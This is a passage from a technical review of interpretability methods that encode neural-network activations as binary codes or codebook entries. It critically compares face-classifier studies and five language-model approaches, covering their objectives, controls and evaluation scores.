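where $u$ is the unit's value with Gaussian noise added. It is large when the output is sensitive to that unit. The extra term favours generators that are sensitive to the same units as the classifier's last layer. With it, the cosine similarity between the two lists of sensitivities rose from 0.43 to 0.84 for "smiling", from 0.37 to 0.80 for "attractive" and from 0.51 to 0.85 for "big lips". Training rewards almost exactly this quantity, so the increase confirms that the term works but is not independent evidence that the pictures are faithful.

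Flipping a bit changed the pictures for "attractive" from a younger to an older face, those for "big lips" in skin colour, and those for "smiling" in sex. Gat and colleagues concluded that the classifiers had picked up on age, skin colour and sex. They chose these names by interpreting the pictures themselves.

However, the pictures could look like this even if the classifier used none of the three traits. The pixel loss, binary cross-entropy, is lowest when the generator outputs the average of all the photographs that share an activation. Suppose the last layer kept only whether the person is smiling. The generator would then output the average smiling face, which would look feminine because women smile more often than men in CelebA. Flipping the code would produce the average unsmiling face, which would look more masculine even though the layer contained no separate information about sex.

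The pictures in the paper fit this explanation fairly well. For three people of different ages, skin colours and sexes, the generator produced pictures of a similar young woman. Gat and colleagues themselves explain that the layer keeps mainly label information and the generator has to fill in the rest.

They also deliberately biased the data. They describe one training set as 70 percent smiling women and 30 percent non-smiling men, and another with the sexes exchanged. The pictures for smiling faces were feminine with the first set and masculine with the second. This shows that the method can reveal a correlation in the data. But if the generators were trained on the same sets as the classifiers, the pictures would switch from feminine to masculine whether or not the classifiers relied on sex.

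Gat and colleagues also tested the classifiers without the generator. They edited real photographs with StyleCLIP, which changes an image to fit a text prompt such as "old face" or "female face", and ran the classifiers on the results. Changing the sex of the face raised one "smiling" probability from 0.05 to 0.58 and lowered another from 0.82 to 0.03. Changing skin colour raised a "big lips" probability from 0.26 to 0.68, and changing age raised an "attractive" probability from 0.28 to 0.51.

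This is the best evidence in the paper that the classifiers respond to these traits, but the main text shows only six edited photographs and gives no averages. An editing tool might also add a smile when the prompt asks for a female face, which researchers could check by having people rate the expression before and after the edit. The edits test whether the classifiers respond to the named traits, but researchers would need to encode the edited photographs to see whether the bits change along with those traits.

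A correct explanation can also be too obvious to be useful. If flipping a bit makes the generated face stop smiling, we learn only that a smile classifier responds to smiles. *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations With Diverse Valuable Explanations* (2021) addresses this on CelebA by searching a latent space for several different changes that affect the prediction, while excluding trivial ones.

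### Rewarding influence during training

The ELBO doesn't depend on the later layers of the target network, so a bit may describe something the classifier never uses. *Unsupervised Causal Binary Concepts Discovery with VAE for Black-box Model Explanation* (Tran, Akimoto and colleagues, 2021) adds the bits' influence on the classifier to the training objective. Its variational autoencoder models the input images instead of a hidden layer. Each decoded image goes through the whole classifier, so the results show how the classifier responds to images but don't locate a concept in any layer.

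Each concept has a binary switch $\gamma_i$ and a continuous strength $\alpha_i$, and the decoder receives their product:

$$\psi_i=\gamma_i\,\alpha_i.$$

In a picture of a letter, the switch might control whether there is a bottom stroke, and the strength might control its length. When the switch is off, their product is zero, so the strength has no effect. A strength near zero would make "on" look like "off", so Tran and colleagues draw a Gaussian number, take its absolute value and add 0.5. The decoder also receives continuous variables without switches, for traits such as slant that shouldn't affect the class.

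The causal term rewards the mutual information between the switches and the predicted class $Y$:

$$I(\gamma;Y)=H(Y)-\sum_{\gamma}p^*(\gamma)\,H(Y\mid\gamma).$$

To estimate the mutual information between the switches and the classifier's prediction, the method goes through every combination of switches, draws random values for the continuous variables, decodes the images and records the predictions. For example, a switch that is on half the time and changes the probability of "E" from 0.1 to 0.9, with one alternative class, contributes 0.37 nats out of a possible 0.69. Going through every combination is practical for three switches but not for a forty-bit code.

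The weights $p^*(\gamma)$ come from averaging the encoder's probabilities over the dataset, which allows switches to be correlated. Independence would be a poor assumption, because the middle and bottom strokes tend to occur together in the letter E. When Tran and colleagues used the model's factorised prior instead, some runs had high estimated mutual information but little effect on the classifier's predictions.

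Two further penalties make the switches easier to interpret. One keeps the total change in pixel values small, and the other penalizes removing ink when a switch turns on or adding ink when it turns off.

On handwritten letters from A to F, the model learned switches that Tran and colleagues identified as the bottom, middle and right strokes. They could then explain a prediction of "E" by the presence of the bottom and middle strokes and the absence of the right stroke. Removing the bottom stroke changes the classifier's answer to "F", removing the middle stroke changes it to "C", and adding the right stroke changes it to "B". They also tested classifiers for the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9 and for three kinds of clothing, using two switches each.

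To measure influence, the paper takes all the images whose reconstruction the classifier assigns to class $u$, sets a switch, and computes the fraction that move to class $v$. This correctly uses the decoded image before the change as the baseline. The paper then adds up these fractions over all pairs of classes. The printed formula includes pairs with $u=v$, which would give every model the same total, so the intended sum must leave them out.

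On the digits, Tran and colleagues report finding no causal binary concepts when they left out the causal term. With the causal term but without the interpretability penalties, one switch replaced 4, 7 and 9 with 1. Its effect was large, but it didn't explain what makes a digit look like a 1. With the penalties, a switch for the top stroke separated 7 from 1, which is a better explanation.

Because the causal term rewards bits for influencing the classifier, a strong effect mainly shows that the optimisation succeeded. Reporting it is like training on the "eyeglasses" label and then reporting that a bit agrees with "eyeglasses". If a bit learned only from reconstruction affected the classifier, that would be a discovery, because nothing in the training required it.

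The reward could also lead to misleading concepts, because it favors small pixel changes that greatly change the prediction. Adversarial examples, images altered slightly to fool a classifier, also fit that description. The risk is limited because the decoder has to reproduce ordinary letters. The strokes it learned are plainly visible, so they are probably not adversarial. Erasing the bottom stroke from real examples of "E" and checking whether the classifier predicts "F" would test this directly.

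The choice of concept is still informative because no one specified strokes in advance, although the penalties on pixels favoured something like them. But different runs found different concepts, and Tran and colleagues warn that users might keep retraining until they get a set they like. The penalties made runs more consistent, but the comparison covered only the best four of ten runs. Tran and colleagues also note that switches may not suit traits such as colour or length, and that interpretable concepts could be harder to obtain in more complicated domains.

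### Activations that no input produces

Flipping a bit can produce a combination that never occurs in the data. The decoder will still output an activation, and the later layers will still compute a prediction from it, but neither was trained on such a case.

For example, suppose that on the earlier dataset without bearded women, the first hidden unit $h_1$ is 1 for men and 0 for women, and the second, $h_2$, is 1 for people with beards. Suppose also that one unit in the next layer computes $\max(0,\,h_2-h_1)$ and has a large effect on the output.

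| Case | Activation $(h_1,h_2)$ | Next-layer unit |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Clean-shaven man | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Bearded man | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Bearded man with "male" flipped off | (0, 1) | 1 |

The unit is inactive for every photograph in the dataset and becomes active only after the bit is flipped. A researcher would see a large change in the output and might conclude that the classifier uses sex, although this unit doesn't affect its ordinary predictions.

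*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that several common interventions move activations outside their natural distribution. This is harmless for some claims, such as when later layers ignore the direction of the shift. In other cases it activates what the paper calls hidden pathways, as in the table. The paper partly remedies this by training interventions to keep activations close to natural ones along the directions that matter. This worked in simple settings, but it reduces harmless and harmful departures alike, and the paper offers no general way to tell them apart. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), one obstacle is that nobody knows which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason, so there is no ground truth for testing a method that detects the bad ones.

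The face classifiers of Gat and colleagues are less exposed to this problem because only one linear layer follows the activation. That layer has no inactive units that an unusual activation could switch on, so the score still changes linearly. But the image their generator produces from an activation unlike any in training may mean very little. Flipping bits in an earlier layer could reveal more about how the classifier combines concepts, but more of the network could then behave abnormally.

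### Checking a flip

The simplest precaution is to flip a bit only when the resulting code occurs in the data. This works for three bits, but with forty, even an ordinary new photograph may have a code that never appeared before. Researchers can instead count how often the new value of bit $k$ occurs together with the value of each other bit. With forty bits, this takes only 39 counts per flip, and researchers could use them to detect the problem with turning "male" off for a bearded man. Flipping "beard" as well would produce a code that does occur, but the effect would then be due to both flips rather than to "male" alone.

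These counts can miss rare combinations of three or more bits, so it helps to check the activations too. Researchers can compare the distance from the flipped activation $h_1$ to the nearest real activation with the same distance for the unflipped $h_0$. They need $h_0$ as a baseline because decoded activations lack the noise of real ones and are already somewhat unusual. They can also run $h_1$ back through the encoder. If bit $k$ returns to its old value, or several other bits change, the decoder didn't produce the activation that the new code describes.

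To test whether an effect is specific to the bit, researchers can add a random vector of the same length as $h_1-h_0$ to $h_0$ and record the change in output. This control is weak in a wide layer. With 2,000 hidden units, a random vector typically has only about 2 percent of its length along any given direction, including the one that separates the classes. Better controls are the difference between two randomly chosen real activations, rescaled to the same length, or a flip of another bit that moves the activation equally far. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes a control of the second kind.

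That study belongs to a newer line of work that has largely replaced binary codes with sparse autoencoders. Scopus, a citation database, lists only nine citations for the paper by Gat and colleagues. That paper and the work of Tran and colleagues are best read as early demonstrations on small classifiers. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders to vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, and treats each feature as a hypothesis to test by intervention. The aircraft study sets a feature to zero in the final feature stage of a ConvNeXt classifier, either at the position where it is strongest or at all 49 positions in the layer's grid. It compares the result with suppressing a random feature and with encoding and decoding the features unchanged. It also records the classifier's score, its confidence and its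 margin over other classes, so it can detect an effect even when the predicted class stays the same. The experiments on faces measured the effect of encoding and decoding but had no random control. All of these checks would work equally well for bits.

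## Binary codes and codebooks fitted to language models

The experiments on face classifiers used bit probabilities, a prior and a loss based on the ELBO. The five methods for language models described here also use a discrete code, but not the ELBO. In the two that use bits, Cho and colleagues penalise the entropy of the code over a batch of activations, and Quirke and colleagues limit how many bits can be on for each token.

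The other three describe an activation with entries from a codebook. One of these is CLVQ-VAE, which Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*. Its name includes "variational", but its loss contains no divergence from a prior. Variational sparse autoencoders keep the ELBO, but their latent variables are graded feature strengths, each with a probability distribution, rather than discrete codes.

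### An entropy penalty in place of the rate

The Binary Autoencoder of Cho and colleagues combines the thresholded encoder described earlier with a linear decoder. By default it has four times as many bits as the activation has entries, so an activation from Llama 3.2-1B, with 2,048 entries, gets 8,192 bits. For a batch of $n=512$ activations, the loss is

$$\frac1n\sum_h\lVert h-\hat h\rVert+\alpha_e\sum_k H(p_k)+\alpha_c\sum_{j\neq k}\big|\operatorname{cov}(z_j,z_k)\big|,$$

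where $p_k$ is the fraction of the batch for which bit $k$ is on and $H(p_k)$ is the entropy of that bit. Both weights are $10^{-7}$. Gradients pass through the threshold by a straight-through estimator that uses the slope of a sigmoid.

The entropy term has nearly the same effect as the rate, which is also a sum of entropies when the encoder is deterministic and the priors are learned. This loss is therefore close to a negative ELBO with priors re-estimated for every batch.

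The paper prints $H(p)$ as $-p\log_2 p$, which omits the term for the off state. This formula gives 0.33 for a bit that is on 10 percent of the time and 0.14 for one that is on 90 percent of the time, so it would favour bits that are nearly always on. The full entropy is 0.47 in both cases. The software probably uses the full version, because the printed one would give half the correct value in the paper's test on fair coin flips. Even the full version does not penalise a bit that is almost always on more than one that is almost always off.

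After training, Cho and colleagues estimate the entropy of a set of activations by calculating each bit's entropy from how often it is on across the set, then adding these entropies. The sum equals the entropy of the code only if the bits are independent, and otherwise it is too high. The covariance term is meant to reduce this error, but it misses dependence that appears only among three or more bits. For example, if a code consists of two independent fair bits and their XOR, the estimate is three bits, but the true entropy is two.

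The covariance term also affects how often bits are on. If all 8,192 bits are independent and each is on 1 percent of the time, chance alone produces small covariances in a batch of 512. Across 67 million ordered pairs, these add up to a penalty of about 0.0013, compared with 0.00007 for the entropy term. The chance covariances shrink when bits are on less often, so the covariance term probably does more than the entropy term to make the code sparse.

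The effective weight of the entropy term depends on the units of the reconstruction error. The Binary Autoencoder's printed formula uses the length of the error vector, but the reported values, from 0.004 to 0.04 for the smaller model, look more like a mean squared error per entry. If so, the objective favors adding a bit of entropy whenever that lowers the total squared error by at least 0.0002. An ELBO with a learned noise variance would require a reduction of 0.006 to 0.055, 27 to 270 times as much, so the Binary Autoencoder's entropy penalty would then be weak by comparison.

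### Entropy estimates on synthetic data and on Llama

To test the estimate, Cho and colleagues chose $r$ perpendicular directions in a 2,048-dimensional space and generated each example by summing a random subset of them, including each direction independently with probability 1/2. The true entropy is therefore $r$ bits. The estimates were close to $r$ for values up to 512, but too high when the two penalties were switched off. The synthetic data exactly match the assumptions of a linear decoder. The test also checks only the total entropy, so it doesn't show that individual bits matched individual directions.

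Cho and colleagues then trained a separate autoencoder for each layer and token position of Llama 3.2-1B. The estimated entropy rose with the length of the preceding text and then levelled off, staying below 700 bits. In deeper layers, it levelled off later and at higher values. They interpret the plateau as a limit on how much earlier text a layer can hold.

Comparing layers is complicated because the penalty weights stayed the same while the reconstruction errors grew with depth. If the activations grow in magnitude from layer to layer, the fixed weights allow deeper layers more bits, even if those layers contain no more information relative to the scale of their activations.

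A second experiment used prompts that ask for the sentiment of a film review, with zero to eight solved examples before the question. More examples made the prompt longer and the answers more accurate, but lowered the entropy at the last token. Cho and colleagues suggest that the examples help the model discard information about the review that the task doesn't need. This comparison is easier to trust than the one between depths because the layer can stay the same.

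### How many of the bits people could name

The main comparison used activations from four layers of Llama 3.2-1B and one layer of the 3B version. Cho and colleagues trained on about 6.6 million activations per layer, then collected the tokens for which each bit was most informative. GPT-4.1 described what some of these tokens had in common and judged whether the description fitted other tokens from the same bit. The score is the share of "yes" answers. The next table compares the Binary Autoencoder with a top-k sparse autoencoder, which keeps the 15 strongest features for each token.

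| Layer | Error, binary | Error, top-k | Active features, binary | Active features, top-k | Score, binary | Score, top-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, layer 5 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 3,012 | 3,531 | 0.439 | 0.445 |
| 1B, layer 9 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 4,675 | 3,179 | 0.394 | 0.461 |
| 1B, layer 11 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 5,464 | 3,417 | 0.382 | 0.452 |
| 1B, layer 14 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 6,120 | 2,702 | 0.323 | 0.418 |
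| 3B, layer 20 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 9,308 | 3,234 | 0.348 | 0.425 |

The Binary Autoencoder had the most active features of any method at four of the five layers, but the top-k model had lower error and a higher average score than it did at all five. Cho and colleagues see no significant difference in reconstruction between their method and the baselines. However, an ordinary sparse autoencoder reached an error of 0.00003 at layer 14, more than a thousand times lower than theirs. Its sparsity penalty was very weak, so it is a poor standard for sparse codes, but it shows how much a less restricted description can preserve.

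A compression test on text from novels helps interpret the errors. The test stores only the bits that differ from their usual value. At the paper's threshold, this recovers the code exactly, so any loss comes from the autoencoder. The cosine similarity between original and reconstructed activations was 0.68 at layer 5 and 0.82 at layer 14. A reconstruction with a similarity of 0.68 captures at most 46 percent of an activation's squared length, even with the best rescaling. The paper attributes the low similarity to errors in the radial direction, but changing a vector's length doesn't affect its cosine similarity, so the reconstructed vectors' directions must be wrong too.

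Cho and colleagues argue that their average score is lower because the method also finds complex features that are hard to describe. Some of the examples support this. One low-scoring bit responds to word fragments ending in "em", a pattern that is easier for a person to spot than for a model that processes text as tokens. Other low-scoring bits respond to function words with no obvious similarity. High-scoring bits include ones for body parts and for verbs of looking.

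The Binary Autoencoder's average score also improves when its lowest-scoring bits are dropped. At layer 11, its best 3,500 bits average 0.574, compared with 0.452 for all the features of the top-k model. A fair comparison should apply this selection to both methods. Dropping only the top-k features that scored zero leaves 2,684 features with an average of about 0.575. This removes the Binary Autoencoder's advantage in average score, although it still has more features at that level.

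The scores measure only precision, because the judge receives only tokens for which the bit is on. An overly broad name can therefore score well, as "animal" did for the neuron that responds to pets. The paper's count of interpretable features is also lenient, since it includes every feature that scores above zero.

To test whether the features could affect the target network, Cho and colleagues compared average codes for prompts with and without solved examples, kept the 256 largest differences and decoded them into a single vector. Adding this vector to the activations of prompts without examples raised accuracy on film reviews more than adding vectors from the sparse autoencoders did. This is evidence that the decoder's directions affect the model's output, though the intervention used averages over many codes and changed hundreds of features at once.

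A variant decodes groups of bits as binary numbers, so that two bits give a feature four possible strengths. At layer 11, with the number of features held constant, using two bits per feature instead of one lowered the error from 0.0110 to 0.0077, but using four lowered it only to 0.0066. The number of active features fell from 5,464 to 2,841, which Cho and colleagues attribute to one-bit codes splitting a graded quantity across several features. The lower error fits the idea that some of the layer's content is graded, but it could also come from these models having more bits available.

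### Forcing sparse features to zero or one

Quirke and colleagues changed an existing sparse method as little as possible. Their coder keeps the $k$ strongest features for each token and sets them all to one. Most of their experiments use transcoders, which predict a network block's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single activation. Their transcoders also have a linear path that bypasses the features. They trained on the small language models SmolLM2-135M and SmolLM2-1.7B, mainly with $k=32$ and 10 billion tokens.

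For each layer tested, Llama 3.1 described 100 features using examples that covered the whole range of activation strengths. It then used each description to classify 50 texts that activated the feature and 50 that did not. In the "detection" test, it judged whether the feature was active anywhere in a text, and in the "fuzzing" test, whether the feature was active on a highlighted token.

On the smaller model, the binary coders matched or beat the continuous ones in average fuzzing F1 at every layer and every $k$. But replacing the original block with a binary coder raised the language model's prediction loss more than replacing it with a continuous one.

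The average hides the very frequent, hard-to-interpret features that binary coders produce. In layer 9 of SmolLM2-135M, the most frequent one fired on over half of all tokens, while no continuous feature fired on more than 10 percent. An ordinary average gives such a feature the same weight as one that fires once in 10,000 tokens, so Quirke and colleagues also weight each feature by its firing rate $f_i$:

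$$\text{weighted }F_1=\frac{\sum_i f_i\,F_{1,i}}{\sum_i f_i}.$$

Suppose 99 features each fire on 0.1 percent of tokens and have an F1 of 0.9, while one feature fires on half of all tokens and has an F1 of 0.4. The ordinary average F1 is 0.895, but the average weighted by firing frequency is 0.48. The weighted average is more useful for explaining what the network did with a particular text, because it describes a feature picked at random from those active on a token rather than from the whole list.

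After this adjustment, the continuous coders often did slightly better than the binary ones on SmolLM2-135M. Quirke and colleagues conclude that they "cannot recommend binary sparse coders for most purposes", although their results for the larger model favor the binary coders.

| Score on SmolLM2-1.7B | Binary | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing F1, ordinary average | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Fuzzing F1, weighted by frequency | 0.801 | 0.658 |
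| Detection F1, ordinary average | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Detection F1, weighted by frequency | 0.702 | 0.670 |

Weighting shrinks the binary coder's lead in detection from 0.169 to 0.032, but the binary coder stays ahead on every measure. The larger model's result comes from only one training run, compared with three for the smaller model, so it is not conclusive, but it weakens the general claim that frequent features cancel the benefit of binary ones. As a baseline for the scores, a judge that always answers "yes" has an F1 of 0.667 when there are equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts, almost the same as the continuous coder's detection score.

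High scores can also be misleading. One binary feature with perfect scores responds to "search" and related words but stays off for some occurrences of the same words. The test missed this because its non-activating texts were chosen at random, and few would contain these words. Testing on non-activating texts that do contain them would have revealed the problem.

Another test used small classifiers to predict labelled concepts from a few features. In the paper's table, binary coders did better than continuous ones at three of four layers before extra fine-tuning, for instance by 66.9 to 60.3 at layer 9, but worse at the first layer, by 64.5 to 69.4. Fine-tuning did not change this pattern. The table conflicts with the paper's text, according to which binary coders did worse before fine-tuning.

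In the other test, Quirke and colleagues grouped binary features by fuzzing score, gave each group about the same total number of activations, and switched off one group at a time. Nearly all the groups had a similar effect on the language model's loss, and only two groups with very high scores had a larger one. Therefore, features that are easy to describe are usually no more important to the network than other features.

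### Two verdicts on frequent bits

Cho and colleagues report that binary codes avoid very frequent features, but Quirke and colleagues report that binary codes create them. The training objectives explain part of the difference. Keeping 32 features per token does not limit how often each feature is used, so one feature can be on for half of all tokens. An entropy penalty adds one bit per token for that feature, compared with 0.01 bits for a feature that is on for 0.1 percent of tokens. The chance covariances also discourage frequent features.

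The scoring of the Binary Autoencoder would also tend to miss frequent bits. Cho and colleagues rank each token's bits by what they call burstiness, $\log_2|z_k-\bar z_k|$, where $\bar z_k$ is the bit's average value. A bit that is usually off gets nearly the maximum of zero when it turns on, while a bit that is on half the time always gets $-1$. Only the ten burstiest bits for each token count towards the scores, so a bit that is always changing would rarely be included, however much of the reconstruction depends on it. Burstiness can also select a bit that is usually on when it turns off.

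The activation frequency plots in the Binary Autoencoder paper show fewer frequent features than sparse autoencoders have, but the interpretability scores leave out the kind of feature that changed the result for Quirke and colleagues. A fair comparison would use the raw bits, weight them by how often they are on, and include examples where they are off. It would also hold reconstruction error constant, since a code can always be made easier to interpret by encoding less information.

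Quirke and colleagues also tried dividing the features into $k$ groups with exactly one active feature per group, which amounts to $k$ categorical variables. This let them train with Gumbel-Softmax, which had been unstable with the top-k rule. This version reconstructed activations better than their other binary coder. With a single group, the description of each activation would be one choice from a list, as in a basic codebook.

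### How a codebook works

A codebook contains $K$ learned vectors $c_1,\dots,c_K$. The procedure in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* is typical:

```
for each activation h in the batch:
    e     = encoder(h)
    j     = index of the codebook vector nearest to e
    h_hat = decoder(c_j)

    loss  = |h - h_hat|^2 + w * |e - c_j|^2

    pass the decoder's gradient from c_j straight to e
    update the encoder and decoder
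    move c_j towards the average e assigned to it

replace entries that no activation has chosen for 100 steps
```

The choice of nearest vector has no useful derivative, so the straight-through estimator copies the gradient at $c_j$ to $e$. The second term in the loss, the commitment loss, changes only the encoder and reduces the error from this copying by keeping $e$ close to $c_j$.

Training sets each codebook vector to a running average of the encoder outputs assigned to it. For each batch, it multiplies the running count and sum of those outputs by 0.99, adds the batch's count and sum, and divides the new sum by the new count to get the vector.

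Codebook entries can fall out of use, because an entry that is never the nearest to an encoder output receives no updates. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* initializes the codebook with encoder outputs that are far apart, and later replaces unused entries with the outputs that the current codebook represents worst. Garg and colleagues instead sample from the five nearest entries during training, favouring closer ones, so that entries other than the nearest also get some use.

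In the two-bit example with activation $(2.1,\,0.9)$, if a codebook contained the four decoded vectors, its nearest entry would also be $(2,1)$. But the codebook has to learn this vector for "smiling with eyeglasses" separately, while the binary code's linear decoder gets it by adding the vectors for "smiling" and "eyeglasses". Without that entry, the nearest one would be $(2,0)$, and the description would omit the eyeglasses.

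One choice from $K$ entries carries at most $\log_2 K$ bits. Both codebook papers from 2025 and 2026 use 400 entries, which gives a maximum of 8.6 bits. That is enough to represent every combination of eight independent yes/no concepts, but not nine, whereas 40 separate bits can represent every combination of 40 such concepts.

The restriction also makes it harder to name concepts and to change them separately. If a concept such as "past tense" is spread evenly over ten entries used only for past-tense inputs, each entry has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, so its F1 is only 0.18. Changing an input's entry can change tense, topic and sentiment together. Codebook entries are better suited to naming kinds of input than separate properties of an input.

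The training objective is still loosely connected to the ELBO. With a uniform prior and a deterministic encoder, the rate is always $\ln K$, or 5.99 nats for 400 entries, which leaves only the reconstruction error to train on. The ELBO doesn't include the commitment loss or the running averages.

### Codebook Features and CLVQ-VAE

*Codebook Features* (2023), by Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, was an early version of this idea for language models. According to Quirke and colleagues, it inserts codebooks into the layers of a language model and fine-tunes the model to work with them. Each codebook selects the $k$ entries with the highest cosine similarity to the activation. Selecting several entries rather than one allows combinations. The features were highly interpretable and could steer the model's output.

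In this approach the codebook is part of the network, so the network certainly uses its entries. But fine-tuning changes the model, so the codebook may have caused any discrete representation of a concept found in the fine-tuned model.

CLVQ-VAE leaves the target network frozen. Garg and colleagues assign each word's activation in one layer to one of 400 codebook entries and train a decoder to predict the activations four layers later. They used BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned for classification, along with prompted Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-3B models. The tasks were to classify film reviews by sentiment, online comments by toxicity and news articles by topic.

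The decoder also receives the lower layer's encoded activations before quantisation. Garg and colleagues included this direct route so that the codebook could concentrate on high-level concepts, but accurate predictions therefore needn't depend on the codebook. For RoBERTa on film reviews, the lowest validation error in the standard setup was 0.033. This error reflects both the codebook and the direct route, so it doesn't measure how much the codebook entries preserve. When Garg and colleagues removed the direct route, the codebook vectors became more alike in eight of nine settings.

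The average description also used less than the full 8.6 bits. In one comparison for RoBERTa on film reviews, the 400 entries had a perplexity of 139, meaning their entropy equalled that of 139 equally common entries, or 7.1 bits per word. The Binary Autoencoder's estimates for activations in Llama reached nearly 700 bits, so the two methods describe hidden layers at very different levels of detail.

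To test the entries, Garg and colleagues found the word that contributed most to a prediction and looked up its codebook vector. They removed that vector's direction from the sentence vector and measured how well a probe could still predict the label. The next table shows some of the results and two controls.

| Model and task | Original accuracy | Without the chosen entry's direction | Without another entry's direction | Without a random direction |
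|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 0.878 | 0.059 | 0.620 | 0.819 |
| BERT, film reviews | 0.825 | 0.531 | 0.776 | 0.824 |
| Qwen, film reviews | 0.873 | 0.611 | 0.706 | 0.875 |
| Qwen, news topics | 0.888 | 0.754 | 0.714 | 0.888 |

The chosen entry mattered more than other entries in eight of the nine settings with this control, all except news topics in Qwen. The control is a little too easy to beat because it was biased toward entries far from the chosen one.

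The largest drop, to an accuracy of 0.059 on film reviews, is the hardest to interpret. The reviews have two classes, so the probe would be right about half the time if the altered vectors had lost all information about sentiment. Instead it was wrong on nearly every review, which means that the vectors still contained the sentiment in reversed form.

Removing a direction can easily make a good review look negative without erasing its sentiment. Suppose the first coordinate of a sentence vector is common to all reviews and the second is positive for good ones. If the sentence is $(1,\,0.5)$ and the codebook vector is $(1,\,1)$, removing that direction leaves $(0.25,\,-0.25)$, whose second coordinate is negative. The accuracy drop is also measured with a separate probe, so it reflects what can be read from the layer, not what the language model uses.

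CLVQ-VAE had the lowest accuracy after removal in five of the 12 combinations of model and task. A clustering method was lowest in three, a single-layer codebook (one that reconstructs its own layer) in two, and sparse autoencoders in two. CLVQ-VAE did better than the cross-layer sparse autoencoder in 10 combinations and better than the single-layer codebook in nine, though several of the differences from the codebook were small compared with the variation between seeds.

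The same word can be assigned to different entries depending on its context. RoBERTa's activation for "entertainment" went to one entry in negative reviews and another in positive reviews. Of all the words assigned to the first entry, 91 percent came from negative reviews, and 97 percent of those assigned to the second came from positive reviews. This separation is less surprising because the network had been fine-tuned to predict whether a review was positive or negative.

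Four language models rated the words or sentences for each entry from 1 to 3, according to how well they supported the prediction. CLVQ-VAE averaged 1.89, compared with 1.82 for the single-layer codebook, 1.80 for the sparse autoencoder and 1.68 for clustering. All four averages are below the score for "fair". According to the abstract, the judges ranked CLVQ-VAE first in 66.7 percent of comparisons. This means that CLVQ-VAE had the higher average rating in 24 of 36 pairwise comparisons, and it does not measure the size of the differences.

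Garg and colleagues also showed word clouds to 14 people and asked them to guess, without seeing the sentence, which sentiment the classifier had predicted. They guessed correctly 78 percent of the time with word clouds from CLVQ-VAE, compared with 54 percent for clustering, and also agreed with one another much more. However, the study used only 19 sentences, and because the participants nearly always agreed, adding more people wouldn't have made up for this. It also didn't compare CLVQ-VAE with sparse autoencoders. People could tell whether a group of words suggested a positive or negative prediction, which is easier than naming a specific concept.

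### Vector Quantized Latent Concepts

*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* uses the same three tasks and similar versions of the same four models, but reconstructs the last layer from the codebook alone. After training, it averages the encoder outputs assigned to each entry to get the concept vector. The words assigned to the entry describe the concept. On news articles, for example, separate entries contained baseball players, football clubs and terms for economic data.

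The paper presents the method mainly as an alternative to clustering that needs fewer computing resources. On 500,000 activations from Qwen, training took about nine minutes and 2.5 gigabytes of memory, while K-means clustering took seven minutes and 17.5 gigabytes. Hierarchical clustering, which compares every pair of activations, needed 229 gigabytes for 200,000 activations and failed on larger sets. The method uses less memory than K-means largely because it processes the data in small batches, which K-means can also do.

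Its ablation test removes the concept's direction from the vector that determines the prediction and measures the change in the target model's confidence. This tests whether the model uses the concept more directly than a probe's accuracy does. Across 12 settings, including those with BERT, the codebook produced the largest change in seven. Its advantage was clearest for Llama and Qwen. On toxicity in Llama, the codebook changed confidence by 0.123, compared with 0.080 for hierarchical clustering and 0.050 for K-means. In RoBERTa, the three methods were within 0.02 of one another on every task.

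Removing the direction changed 88 percent of RoBERTa's predictions on news articles. With four equally common classes, replacing each prediction with a random guess would change only 75 percent. As before, the intervention may therefore be pushing the vector towards another class, not just removing a concept.

Three language models also ranked the explanations for 50 examples in each setting. The codebook had the best average rank in eight of 12 settings and hierarchical clustering in three. K-means did best in the remaining one, news topics in Llama, with an average rank of 1.19 against 2.08 for the codebook.

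Whether the codebook has a larger effect than a sparse autoencoder depends on how the autoencoder's features are used. The paper first assigned each token to its strongest sparse feature and averaged the activations in each group, which turns the autoencoder into something like a codebook. On news articles in Qwen, removing these averages changed confidence by 0.338, compared with 0.444 for the codebook. Switching off the sparse features directly had a larger effect than the codebook in some cases. With the five strongest features switched off, the change was 0.327 for toxicity in Qwen, compared with 0.304 for the codebook, and 0.229 for news topics in Gemma, compared with 0.180. These interventions remove different amounts of the activation, so a larger effect doesn't necessarily mean a better concept.

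### A comparison of the five methods

None of these experiments tests a binary variational autoencoder on a language model. Researchers could build one from the Binary Autoencoder by keeping its activations, 8,192 bits and linear decoder, and replacing its threshold and batch entropies with bit probabilities and learned priors. The exact gradient for linear decoders would then remove the need for a straight-through estimator. Comparing the two models at equal reconstruction error would show whether the ELBO itself makes the bits easier to name.

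| Method | Latent type | Objective | Target models | Reconstruction cost | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary Autoencoder, Cho and colleagues | Independent switches, four per entry of the activation | Error, entropy and covariance over a batch | Llama 3.2-1B and 3B | Higher error than a top-k sparse autoencoder at all five layers | Names judged by language models, steering |
| Binary sparse coders, Quirke and colleagues | A fixed number of active bits per token | Error only | SmolLM2-135M and 1.7B | Larger rise in prediction loss than continuous coders | Names tested on new texts, probing, ablation |
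| Codebook Features | Several entries from a codebook | Fine-tuning of the network itself | Language models with added codebooks | The altered network has to work from the codes | Interpretation and steering |
| CLVQ-VAE, Garg and colleagues | One of 400 entries | Error in a later layer, commitment loss | BERT, RoBERTa, Llama-2-7B, Qwen2.5-3B | Unclear, because information can bypass the codebook | Probe accuracy after ablation, language models and people as judges |
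| *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* | One of 400 entries | Error in the same layer, commitment loss | BERT, RoBERTa, Llama-2-7B, Qwen2.5-3B | Not one of the paper's main evaluation criteria | Model confidence after ablation, language models as judges |

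## What a recovered concept shows about the network

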